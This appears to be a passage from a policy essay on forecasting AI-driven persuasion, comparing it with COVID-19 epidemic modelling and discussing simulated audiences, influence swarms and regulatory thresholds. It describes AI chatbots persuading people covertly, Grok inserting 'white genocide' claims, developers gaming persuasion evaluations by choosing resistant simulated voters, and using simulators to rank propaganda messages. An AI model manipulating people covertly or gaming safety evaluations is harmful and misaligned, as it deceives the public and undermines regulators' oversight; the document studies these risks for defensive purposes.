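Edeling and colleagues measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This averaged 0.195 for the inputs but was 0.61 for deaths in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first scenario and doubled it in the second. Increases of this size aren't unusual for a model with many uncertain inputs. Multiplying eight independent numbers, each with an uncertainty of 0.195, would also roughly triple it. A model of AI persuasion needs five inputs from experiments. Multiplying five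 numbers with the same uncertainty would more than double it, and researchers know most of those five inputs much less precisely.

In the first scenario, the average projection was about twice Report 9's 8,700 deaths, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. Even these wide ranges did not match the actual course of deaths well, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The researchers kept R0 and the rules for starting and stopping measures fixed within each scenario. Varying the other inputs could not correct a wrong scenario or add a process the model lacked.

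Edeling and colleagues point out that Report 9 was never presented as a forecast of deaths in the coming months, but they still think policymakers should have a range instead of a single number. In their second scenario, deaths reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the standard settings, but in under 200 days with other reasonable settings.

### What combining forecasts achieved

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks on their forecasts of deaths in the 50 states one to four weeks ahead. The baseline for comparison was a forecast that weekly deaths would stay at the last week's level. The hub also published an ensemble, which for most of the period was the median of all the forecasts.

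The score penalizes forecasts that give a wide range or miss the real outcome. The table shows the average error relative to the baseline.

| Model | Relative error | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Weakest model | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble was only slightly better than the best single model, but nobody knew in advance which single model would be best. Besides the ensemble, 26 models were compared with the baseline, and nine of them failed to beat it. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location.

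Forecasts became steadily less accurate at longer horizons, without a clear cut-off. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week, and 2.9 to 4 times as large at 20 weeks for the two teams that forecast that far ahead for every state. But the baseline also became less accurate, and most models beat it by more at four weeks than at one. The models were least reliable when the trend changed, generally forecasting too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it receded. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% range contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time.

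Deaths are also one of the easier outcomes to forecast, because they come weeks after infection. Nearly all the models used case counts as an early indication of deaths. Modellers of AI influence have no comparable count of people who have been persuaded by a chatbot but haven't voted yet.

### How long scenarios stayed realistic

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked four to nine teams in each round to project the same four scenarios three to twelve months ahead. In most rounds, the scenarios combined two uncertain conditions, each with a low and a high value, such as vaccine uptake of 70% or 80% and a more or less transmissible variant. Howerton and colleagues evaluated the 14 rounds the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

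For 14 of the 19 scenario assumptions that could be checked, the real values mostly fell between the low and high values the hub had assumed. Data weren't available to check assumptions about distancing and similar measures. In seven of the 14 rounds, new variants that the scenarios hadn't anticipated made the projections out of date, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The hub cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had made it obsolete.

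When the scenarios remained realistic, the ensemble's errors were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a baseline that assumed no change. This comparison somewhat favours the hub, because the researchers chose the most realistic scenarios afterwards. Even then, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained only about 79% of the real outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. The ensemble's errors were also 41% to 104% larger than those of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use newer data.

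The scenario ensemble correctly identified whether cases, hospital admissions and deaths were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of the increases, which hospitals most need to know about. Howerton and colleagues note that projections can still help compare policies, and health officials used them when deciding who should get booster vaccines. Nobody has tested how accurate those comparisons were.

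### When people react to the epidemic

The main mechanism missing from many of these models was voluntary behaviour change. People stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall, whatever the government orders. Report 9 assumed fixed levels of compliance with each policy and did not model these reactions, although it warned that they were highly likely. The version for SAGE, *Impact of NPIs to reduce Mortality and Healthcare Demand*, included the same warning.

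A small calculation shows how much this matters. With an R0 of 2.4, an epidemic stops growing once people have cut their contacts by 58%, because R is then $2.4 \times 0.42 \approx 1$. Suppose people cut their contacts by 10% for every 100 deaths a day. Deaths would then level off at around 580 a day instead of rising until most people had caught the virus. If people reacted half as strongly, the level would double to about 1,170. Raising R0 to 2.6 would increase it only from 580 to about 615. In this example, the public's reaction matters far more than the uncertainty about the virus. (Because deaths lag behind infections, a real epidemic would overshoot and come in waves.)

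Only seven of the 28 models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation explicitly assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast. The scenario hub badly missed the Delta wave in 2021, even though its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right. Howerton and colleagues list people's reaction to low COVID-19 levels early that summer among the likely reasons. The hub did much better with the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was fairly stable and South African data had shown what to expect.

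A projection can also change people's behaviour. If a high forecast of deaths persuades people to stay at home, fewer die and the forecast looks wrong. Likewise, a warning that chatbots could swing an election might turn out wrong because it made voters more suspicious of them. The covert persuasion experiment on basic income found that users were less willing to keep using a chatbot that pushed a view. But nobody has measured how a whole public's trust changes as manipulation becomes more common.

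### The inquiry's estimate of avoidable deaths

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had acted too late but was right to impose the lockdown, since unchecked transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. The inquiry accepted the projections as sufficient reason to act. The chair's statement on its *Module 2 Report* argued that no government could have ignored such advice or tolerated the projected number of deaths.

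The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used a model to estimate the effect of delaying lockdown. According to its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July, or 48% according to the full report. The announcement also suggested that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

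The estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented depends on how fast the virus was spreading in the week before the lockdown, when people were already changing their behaviour. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, locking down a week earlier would have cut infections and deaths by roughly 75%. If voluntary caution had already lengthened the doubling time to a week, the reduction would have been about 50%.

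Critics objected mainly to the certainty of the inquiry's summary, which stated that modelling "has established" the reduction. The head of the statistics regulator, Humpherson (2026), raised this in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. The inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), conceded in a reply under the same title that the wording was too definitive, but noted that the regulator wasn't disputing the inquiry's conclusions. He added that the paper behind the figure had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary restrictions in the preceding week.

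Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, saying that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. An article in UnHerd (2025) also accused the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

Connah replied to the regulator that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. This reasonably defends the general conclusion, but not the precise figure. That figure came from Ferguson's group, and it can't be checked against observation because Britain did not lock down a week earlier. Claims about how many votes an AI campaign changed would have the same problem, with much less data on what happened before and after the campaign.

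### Epidemics and AI influence compared

| | COVID-19 | AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths and hospital admissions | Changed beliefs and votes, which no record attributes to a chatbot |
| Data | Daily death counts | Occasional polls and experiments, and mostly private platform logs |
| Route of transmission | Contact with infected people | Chatbots, feeds, friends and journalists, in unknown proportions |
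| Independent teams | More than 90 in the Forecast Hub | Fewer, and many use the same language models |

Death counts had errors and delays, but they were good enough to score forecasts every week. Votes can be counted too, but a ballot doesn't show why someone chose a candidate. Polls are too imprecise to detect a small effect. To measure a change in support to within one percentage point, a pollster would need to survey about 19,000 people before the campaign and another 19,000 after it, and even then the change could have come from the news.

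Epidemic modellers could also reuse parameters from one country in another because the virus was much the same in Wuhan and in Britain. A persuasion effect measured on the topic of basic income may not apply to abortion, or to a later chatbot. How influence spreads is also less certain. Follow links could account for at most 24% of each of the three hateful Bluesky cascades described earlier, and researchers still disagree about when people need to hear a story from several sources.

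Combining models helps only as far as their errors differ. If $n$ equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average, relative to that of one model, is

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging the predictions of ten models with unrelated errors would make the typical error about 68% smaller than that of one model. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 9%. Ten simulations that all use the same language model would probably be closer to the 9% case, so a useful hub for AI influence would need rule-based models, statistical models and agents running on several different language models.

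Waiting for several teams to agree also takes time. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson pointed out that his centre had published its first estimate of the death rate on 11 February 2020, while the government's modelling committee reported estimates only after 1 March. Shared software could shorten the technical part of such delays. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes a standard system for collecting and scoring forecasts. The system could probably also handle forecasts of polls or shares, but it can't supply the missing outcome data.

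Edeling and colleagues' method transfers best to models of AI influence because it doesn't require outcome data. Researchers can vary every uncertain input in a persuasion model, find the few that matter most, and run experiments to measure those. The number of friends each persuaded person goes on to persuade would be an obvious candidate. But CovidSim's failure to match real deaths shows that the resulting range of predictions can still be too narrow.

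Checking assumptions separately from results, as the scenario hub did, would also work for AI influence. A developer could state how many people it expects to discuss politics with its chatbot, how persuasive the chatbot will be and how fast the effect will fade, then measure all three after six months without needing to know how many votes changed. New language models could make such scenarios obsolete as quickly as new variants did during the pandemic, so the developer would have to update and check them often.

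Weekly forecasts and the evidence that the ensemble was reliable both depend on data that are not available for AI influence. Modellers could average their projections of a chatbot campaign's effect, but without such data they would not learn how often the real effect fell inside the projected range, or which models to weight more heavily next time.

Report 9's case for action didn't depend on an accurate forecast. The report estimated that under milder measures, hospitals would need at least eight times as many critical care beds as they had. Even if that estimate had been four times too high, there would have been only one bed for every two patients who needed one. Projections of AI influence can't be compared with a fixed capacity in this way. The nearest equivalent may be the winning margin in an election, which isn't known until the votes are counted.

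## Simulated audiences used to design influence campaigns

If a simulation is accurate enough to predict how much harm a persuasive chatbot would do, it could also be used to find the most harmful messages. Someone planning an influence campaign could test thousands of messages on simulated voters, compare how different groups react, and send real people only the most effective ones. Advertisers and health agencies also test messages in advance, but simulated people cost much less than focus groups, and platforms can't observe tests run on a private computer. The risk depends mostly on whether messages that work on simulated people also work on real ones.

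### Steering opinion in simulated populations

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether a coordinated group could change the majority view in a simulated forum. They gave 200 language-model agents profiles based on Reddit users and had them discuss a topic for 50 rounds. In a second version, they added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority. The table shows the share of the original 200 that ended up on the added agents' side.

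| Topic | Position of the added agents | Share without them | Share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The size of the shift also depended on how many agents the researchers added, how often they posted, how long they stayed, what tone they took and how many others saw their posts. Some of the shift could remain after the added agents left.

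He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the consensus, which they call weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. But their own figures suggest the opposite, since without the added agents, 89.4% ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism. The experiment therefore shows that topics differ in vulnerability, but not how to tell which ones are vulnerable.

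No people took part, and the "beliefs" were positions that language models expressed in their posts. Without the added agents, the discussions of feminism ended with no opposition at all, which is unlikely on Reddit. Agents that agree so easily may also be unusually easy to steer. He and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January, describes "swarms" of AI accounts that keep consistent identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look widely shared. The paper presents such harms as conditional. In its main historical example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and later research detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that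 AI could remove the cost and labour limits that held back such human-run campaigns.

Some researchers want to use simulation for defence. Defenders can't inspect how an attacker's agents make decisions, so running simulated swarms may be the only reliable way to study such agents and test detectors. Three of these researchers then helped build a simulator for this purpose, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The team compared 13 pairs of runs, with 10,000 simulated civilians in each run. One run in each pair also included 1,000 AI accounts working for a campaign. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

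Olejnik and colleagues state that these figures don't estimate real-world persuasion. A preset formula determined how far each post moved a civilian, using factors such as trust in the source and a language model's rating of the post's persuasiveness. They ran the program with 100,000 civilians only to show that it works at that scale.

### Government and commercial interest

According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), US Special Operations Command wants software that can test campaigns on replicas of individuals and groups. It also wants "comprehensive models of entire societies" for trying out different scenarios. Both are on a list of technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. A spokesperson said that the command's AI tools require human oversight and that its influence operations don't target the American public.

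*Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examines the Chinese military's approach to online influence. *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (Yang, 2024) reports that RAND found Chinese researchers developing a simulated "supernetwork" to test whether AI-made content sways opinion. Li, the researcher in the study's title, had a long career at the Chinese military's top institute for information warfare, according to RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023).

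A wish list and a research project don't show that anyone has used a simulated audience to design a real campaign, though a government that had done so would have little reason to announce it. Private companies such as Aaru already sell polls of simulated people. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers online opinion for government clients. One of its firms, GoLaxy, is experimenting with AI systems that post and comment on their own, but most of the industry's systems still rely on human operators.

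Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told The Intercept that planners who use AI to understand a little-studied country will probably hear what they want to hear. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, likewise describes the most plausible near-term threat as a combination of AI's scale and human knowledge of the local culture. A simulated public can't replace that knowledge if the language model has learned little about the place.

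### The same persuasion tried on people and agents

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, followed much the same steps as a campaign planner would, but for a benign purpose, to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. They first compared seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and chose the four that seemed to work best. They tried these on 1,129 American adults, 1,129 simulated copies of the same people, and 1,200 agents with invented personas. Each participant either read a fixed text or had a short conversation with a chatbot.

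The table shows some of the average changes, as a percentage of the full scale.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated copies | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Environmentally friendly intentions | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

The simulated copies moved between 3.5 and 16 times as far as the people they represented. (The before-and-after averages in the paper imply somewhat larger human changes in the first two rows, 2.6 and 1.5, which would narrow the gap but not close it.) After the intervention, the agents also reported much lower past use of single-use plastic than they had reported before it, although a short chat can't change past behaviour. People's answers to this question hardly changed. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving socially desirable answers.

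People's willingness to share information about the topic also barely changed, while the copies' willingness rose by up to 7 percentage points and the invented personas' by 16 to 26 points. A planner who relied on the agents would therefore greatly overestimate both how many people a message would persuade and how far it would spread.

A planner choosing between messages needs a simulation to rank them correctly more than to estimate the size of their effects, and the evidence on ranking is less clear. Across the four strategies, final support for climate policies among the invented personas had a correlation of −0.91 with final support among real people, which suggests that the simulation ranked the strategies in reverse. But with only four strategies, two unrelated lists would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 9% of the time. The strategies also had such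 similar effects on real people that there was hardly any ranking to predict. The experiment shows that the winners of a large simulated contest can have almost no effect on people, but it doesn't show that simulated rankings are usually wrong.

The best evidence that simulated audiences rank messages as real ones do is the strong correlation, described earlier, between GPT-4's predictions and the results of 70 survey experiments. But those experiments covered many subjects and kinds of message, and telling a strong intervention from a weak one across such a range is probably easier than ranking a thousand similar messages for one campaign.

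Which message wins can also depend on which language model plays the audience. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 runs with four models, 55 policy statements and networks of 18 to 42 agents. When a single agent argued for a statement, the others generally moved towards its position. When a second agent argued the opposite, the average opinion ended up much closer to the view the model expressed without any discussion. A planner who tested two opposing messages this way might therefore learn more about the model's leanings than about how persuasive the messages are.

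### Why the best simulated message disappoints

A simulator exaggerates the effect of its top-scoring message even when its errors average out to zero. A message can score highly because it is persuasive or because the simulator overestimates it, and the top message out of many usually scores highly for both reasons.

Suppose that a set of messages would shift real opinion by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point, and that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation $\varepsilon$. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the winner's simulated and real effects are, on average,

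$$1 + z\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + \frac{z\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the highest score is above the average, typically 1.54 for ten messages and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Messages tested | Simulator error ($\varepsilon$) | Winner's simulated effect | Winner's real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 5.9 | 1.5 |
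| 1,000 | 3 points | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1 point | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 5.6 | 3.3 |

With the less accurate simulator, testing 1,000 messages instead of ten nearly doubles the winning message's simulated effect but adds only half a point to its real effect. The winner is still twice as effective as an average message, so even a poor simulator would be of some use to a campaign.

A simulator would be less useful for choosing messages if some of them had a feature that appeals only to language models. Suppose one message in a hundred contains a phrase that adds 15 points to its effect in the less accurate simulator but nothing to its effect on people. The winner out of 1,000 messages would almost certainly be one of the ten with that phrase, and its average real effect would fall to 1.5 points, no better than from testing ten ordinary messages. Such features are plausible, and hashtags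 may have had this effect in OASIS's million-agent run. The risk is greater when the same language model writes and judges the messages, as in the main runs of IO Factory, because it may rate its own style more highly.

Choosing targets has the same problem. If a planner searches hundreds of simulated groups for the most persuadable one, the search will often pick a group whose persuadability the simulator overestimates. Defenders face it too, since a safety team that reported the most harmful of 1,000 simulated messages would warn of an 11-point effect when the real effect was 2 points.

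### How better validation helps both sides

Researchers can reduce these errors by comparing simulations with human experiments, but doing so also makes the simulations more useful to campaign planners. In the table, the message chosen from ten using the more accurate simulator is slightly better than the one chosen from 1,000 using the less accurate simulator. Publishing a better-validated simulator could therefore help a campaign more than giving it a hundred times as much computing power.

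Simulators may also become useful for choosing propaganda years before they are useful for estimating its harm. A campaign planner needs only a rough ranking of messages and can tolerate some failures, while a regulator needs a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

A campaign would gain a limited amount from simulating its audience. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn from the reactions of real users, and a campaign that can do this has less need for simulated users. A well-chosen message also has little effect if few people see it.

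Some defensive work doesn't require simulating persuasion accurately. To test a detector of coordinated accounts, researchers need realistic posts and activity, but they don't need to know whether anyone changes their mind. Olejnik and colleagues kept the simulated platform in IO Factory separate from the campaign model, which suggests that developers of such systems could share the platform without the campaign model. The platform would still have to be realistic, unlike TeleTwin's channels, which were too similar to one another.

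### Access, publication and data release

Olejnik and colleagues want IO Factory to become shared research infrastructure, with common scenarios, random seeds and reporting rules. Open release would let other researchers find errors and repeat the runs, which many simulation studies badly need, but campaign planners could download the program too. Withholding it might stop less skilled groups. It would probably delay a well-funded government only briefly, because IO Factory runs on OASIS, which other research teams already use, and on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model.

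Developers could instead give only approved researchers access to their simulators, as in the "vetted researcher sandboxes" that Schroeder and colleagues propose as part of an international observatory for AI influence. Deciding whom to approve would be difficult. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation, so a government may not be a neutral gatekeeper. A military agency could also apply for defensive reasons and then use the simulator to plan its own campaigns. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses of this technology are two sides of the same coin. Strict vetting could also exclude journalists and small universities, including those in countries that influence campaigns target.

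Researchers could instead publish their general findings and withhold the most effective messages, prompts and settings. He and colleagues call for balancing openness with preventing misuse, but don't specify what to withhold. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If Huang had withheld the prompt in the Bluesky study, readers couldn't have seen how much of the result came from it. Journals could let reviewers inspect such material in confidence, but a few reviewers will miss errors that the wider field would catch.

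Schroeder and colleagues also want AI developers to submit their models to standardized persuasion "stress-tests". If these tests used simulated people, a model could score highly by exploiting the simulator's errors, and the tests would produce a collection of messages optimized for persuasion. Tests on volunteers would avoid the first problem but would cost more and need ethical safeguards.

The case for restriction is strongest for data on how real people responded to persuasive messages. Simulation software is easy to copy, but detailed records of who changed their mind after which argument are scarce, and a planner would need them to correct a simulator's errors. Schroeder and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers access to platform data in ways that protect privacy. For persuasion data, this could mean letting researchers submit a simulation's predictions and receive only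 a score. Someone could still use repeated scoring to improve a simulator step by step, so the data holder would have to limit attempts. A single score could also hide important faults, such as confusing supporters with opponents. These restrictions would not bind the platforms and AI companies that already hold such records on their own users.

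## Whether simulation results can justify an AI risk threshold

A regulator who restricts a chatbot because of its persuasiveness has to defend the exact level at which the restriction starts. The argument for taking that level from a simulation would go something like this:

1. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is.
2. A simulation can convert that measurement into an amount of harm to society.
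3. The modellers know how far off the simulation could be.
4. Society has agreed how much harm is too much.

If all of this holds, the regulator can find the level of persuasiveness at which the harm would become too great, subtract a margin for error and set the capability threshold there. The measurement is fairly well supported, but the rest of the argument is not.

### Measuring persuasiveness

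Google DeepMind's randomized trials on people measure efficacy (whether the model changes minds) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). An experiment as precise as the one on basic income would need roughly 3,000 participants per model to reliably show that one model was 10% more persuasive than another in an overt conversation.

Recruiting thousands of people for every new model is expensive, so some evaluators use language models as the audience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested how well ten recent models could reverse a simulated voter's attitude and, separately, manipulate simulated votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place at shifting attitudes, succeeding 98.8% of the time, but came seventh at manipulating votes. Doubao Seed 1.8, from ByteDance, came last on attitudes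 and first on votes. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.1, or about 0.5 if attitude change is scored by its average size instead of its success rate. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on only ten models.

Results also depend on which model plays the voter. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to hold its position as a defence against manipulation, which cut the average opinion shift by 62%. The training also changed how the persuading models ranked. OpenAI's o4-mini was the least persuasive of eight models against the original Qwen but the third most persuasive against the trained one. If a regulator let developers choose the simulated voter, developers could get under a risk threshold by choosing one that is hard to persuade.

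A regulator could avoid these problems by prescribing a standard trial on people, with a fixed topic, length and type of participant. Such a trial wouldn't reproduce every real situation, but it could still be useful for comparing AIs, just as crash tests are useful for comparing cars without reproducing every accident. The trial would have to measure more than one outcome, because the petition experiments found almost no correlation between how well different versions of an AI changed attitudes and how many signatures they got.

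### From one conversation to a population

The harm a model causes depends on how a company deploys it as well as on how persuasive it is. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Grok could spread these claims widely because it had many users, even without unusual persuasive skill. A capability threshold would not have prevented this, and no simulation could estimate the harm from the model's persuasiveness alone.

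The simplest conversion multiplies three inputs from the persuasion experiments: the share of people exposed, the effect on each person, and the share of that effect that remains later. The table uses the lowest and highest values.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Effect on an exposed person | 0.057 SD | 0.36 SD | 6.3 |
| Effect remaining | 15% | 60% | 4 |
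| **Average effect on the population** | **0.0004 SD** | **0.13 SD** | **about 300** |

The 5% is an assumption for a topic people rarely discuss with chatbots. The 60% and both effects come from the basic income experiment. The figures for how much of the effect remains come from follow-ups about ten months after conversations on policy and three weeks after conversations on social media.

In the basic income experiment, 0.36 SD corresponded to 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote. At that rate, the population effect would be between 0.02 and 8 points, a range that runs from a shift that would almost never matter in an election to one that would decide many of them.

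This range is wide partly because it multiplies extreme values. The low effect of 0.057 SD already includes some decay, because people answered the final survey up to eight weeks after the chatbot's remarks. If it includes all the decay that matters, the low estimate rises to 0.003 SD and the range shrinks to about 45-fold. The three inputs are also unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest. If each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, independently of the others, 90% of the combinations would lie between 0.0015 and 0.037 SD, which is still a 25-fold range.

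But the inputs are not independent. The 60% exposure came from passing remarks and the 0.36 SD effect from an open debate, and Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't force its users into open debates. If open debates reached 5% of people, they would shift the population by 0.018 SD at first, compared with the 0.034 SD measured for the covert campaign. These two realistic combinations differ by about a factor of two. A simulation that draws every input separately gets its most alarming results by combining 60% exposure with a 0.36 SD effect, which probably no campaign could achieve. It has to draw whole strategies instead, each with its own exposure and effect.

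Of the three inputs, exposure is the most useful to measure. Knowing it exactly would cut the 300-fold range to 25-fold, compared with 48-fold for the effect size and 76-fold for the share remaining. This order depends on the assumption that the lowest plausible exposure is 5%. If it were 10%, the effect size would matter slightly more. Exposure would still be the sensible place to start, because the company that runs the chatbot can count relevant conversations in its own logs. The regulator can also reduce the uncertainty about decay by choosing the date for which it wants an estimate, since the ten-month figure is irrelevant to an election three weeks away.

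The 300-fold range leaves out the effect of people persuading one another. If each change of opinion leads to an average of R further changes of the same size, the cascade formula multiplies the direct effect by 5 when R is 0.8 and by 50 when R is 0.98. That widens the range to 3,000-fold and puts its top value at 6.5 SD, a shift too large to be possible on an ordinary opinion scale. A proper simulation would avoid impossible shifts because it would run out of people to convert, but it would still need a value for R, which is missing. Even the 36,000 exposures in the earlier example left a margin of about ±0.1 on R, which is wider than the gap between 0.8 and 0.98.

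To set a capability threshold, the regulator has to run the calculation backwards. Suppose the most society will accept is an average shift of 0.01 SD, or roughly half a percentage point in the hypothetical vote. Leaving out network effects, the highest acceptable effect of one exposure is

$$E_{\max} = \frac{0.01}{\text{share exposed} \times \text{share remaining}}$$

For the same limit on harm, the threshold is 0.028 SD with the high values for exposure and retention and 1.3 SD with the low values. The overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD. By that measure, existing chatbots are 13 times too persuasive under the first threshold but could become almost four times as persuasive before reaching the second. With an R between 0.8 and 0.98, the threshold falls to between 0.0006 and 0.27 SD, and existing chatbots exceed it in every case. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore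 get it using only plausible inputs.

Simulation would improve on multiplying averages if it used data to set how people differ in how much they use chatbots, whom they talk to and how they react. But when language-model agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend limiting claims to qualitative patterns in the group. They also warn that precise proportions may be unreliable even when the pattern looks right. Estimating how much harm a given level of persuasiveness would cause requires those proportions.

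Simulation results could also change when a supplier updates its model, and a legal limit shouldn't move for that reason. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which simulated survey answers generated in April 2023 differed from those generated in July of the same year. Regulators could prevent such changes by using a fixed open-weight model, but its picture of the public would become outdated.

### Knowing the size of the error

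Engineers often allow for uncertainty in their models by adding a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a version of this for AI. If the evidence can't rule out that an AI model has reached a critical level, the company labels it accordingly and applies safeguards as if it had. On this view, a regulator can use a simulation without knowing its exact error, provided the margin is large enough to cover it.

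Adding a margin works when the possible error is fairly small. In the calculation above, a margin that covered every combination of inputs, even without network effects, would put the threshold at 0.028 SD, about half the effect of the passing remarks about basic income. Practically any chatbot could exceed that threshold. To choose a smaller margin, a regulator would have to judge which inputs are believable, although the simulation was supposed to replace that judgement.

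The existing record can't show how large the error would be either. None of the forecasts described earlier tested how AI persuasion would change a population. In comparisons with individual people, the simulated effects were several times too large in some cases and several times too small in others.

Modellers could build up a record by publishing forecasts before randomized trials of real chatbots. Suppose they made 20 forecasts, each with a 95% range, and the regulator required at least 18 outcomes to fall inside. A simulation whose ranges were right would pass about 92% of the time. One whose ranges contained only 79% of outcomes, as those of the COVID-19 scenario ensemble did, would pass about 18% of the time. Twenty field experiments would be a lot for a university, but perhaps not for a company that constantly tests new features on its users. (The participants would need to consent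 to being persuaded, which the usual tests of button colours don't require.)

Even a record of accurate forecasts would cover only existing chatbots, while a threshold is meant for future ones that are more persuasive. If the forecasts stayed accurate through several generations of models, extrapolating to the next would be more reasonable than it is now, but a jump in ability could still make the forecast wrong.

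### Agreeing how much harm is too much

Simulation results can't establish how much harm society should tolerate. Aviation and nuclear regulators have numerical limits because deaths are easy to count and almost everyone agrees they are bad. Changes in belief are harder to judge because some are beneficial. For example, a simulation that counted every changed mind as harm would show large-scale harm if a chatbot convinced 100,000 people that vaccines are safe.

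Counting only election results has the opposite problem. Suppose two parties run equally manipulative chatbots and each wins over 3% of the other's voters. The result doesn't change, but 3% of each side's voters have been manipulated. Google DeepMind distinguishes harm to a person's ability to decide for themselves from harm caused by the outcome, and its framework covers only harm caused by the outcome. People who care mainly about the ability to decide may not need a simulation, because they can support a rule against hidden persuasive instructions however those instructions affect votes.

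Regulators could avoid the disagreement by comparing the chatbot with something that society already permits. Velez and colleagues note that their covert campaign changed how favourably people see a candidate about as much as campaign advertisements do. A regulator could rule that a chatbot must not move opinion more than legal advertising does. This limit would be easier to agree on than an acceptable number of manipulated votes, and errors common to the estimates for chatbots and advertising would partly cancel out. But viewers usually know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, so many people would reasonably want a stricter limit for covert persuasion.

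Even if a regulator could establish all four premises, the conclusion would have to account for how many people use the model. A moderately persuasive model with 500 million users could do more harm than a very persuasive one with 10,000. The threshold would therefore apply to a model in a particular product with a particular reach, and the company would have to check the model against it again whenever the product changed.

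### Manipulation in current rules and company frameworks

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most explicit set of public rules on this subject. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories must model how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity, but the estimate can be qualitative. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable levels of capability. The code includes simulations as an optional evaluation method and sets no numerical limit for manipulation.

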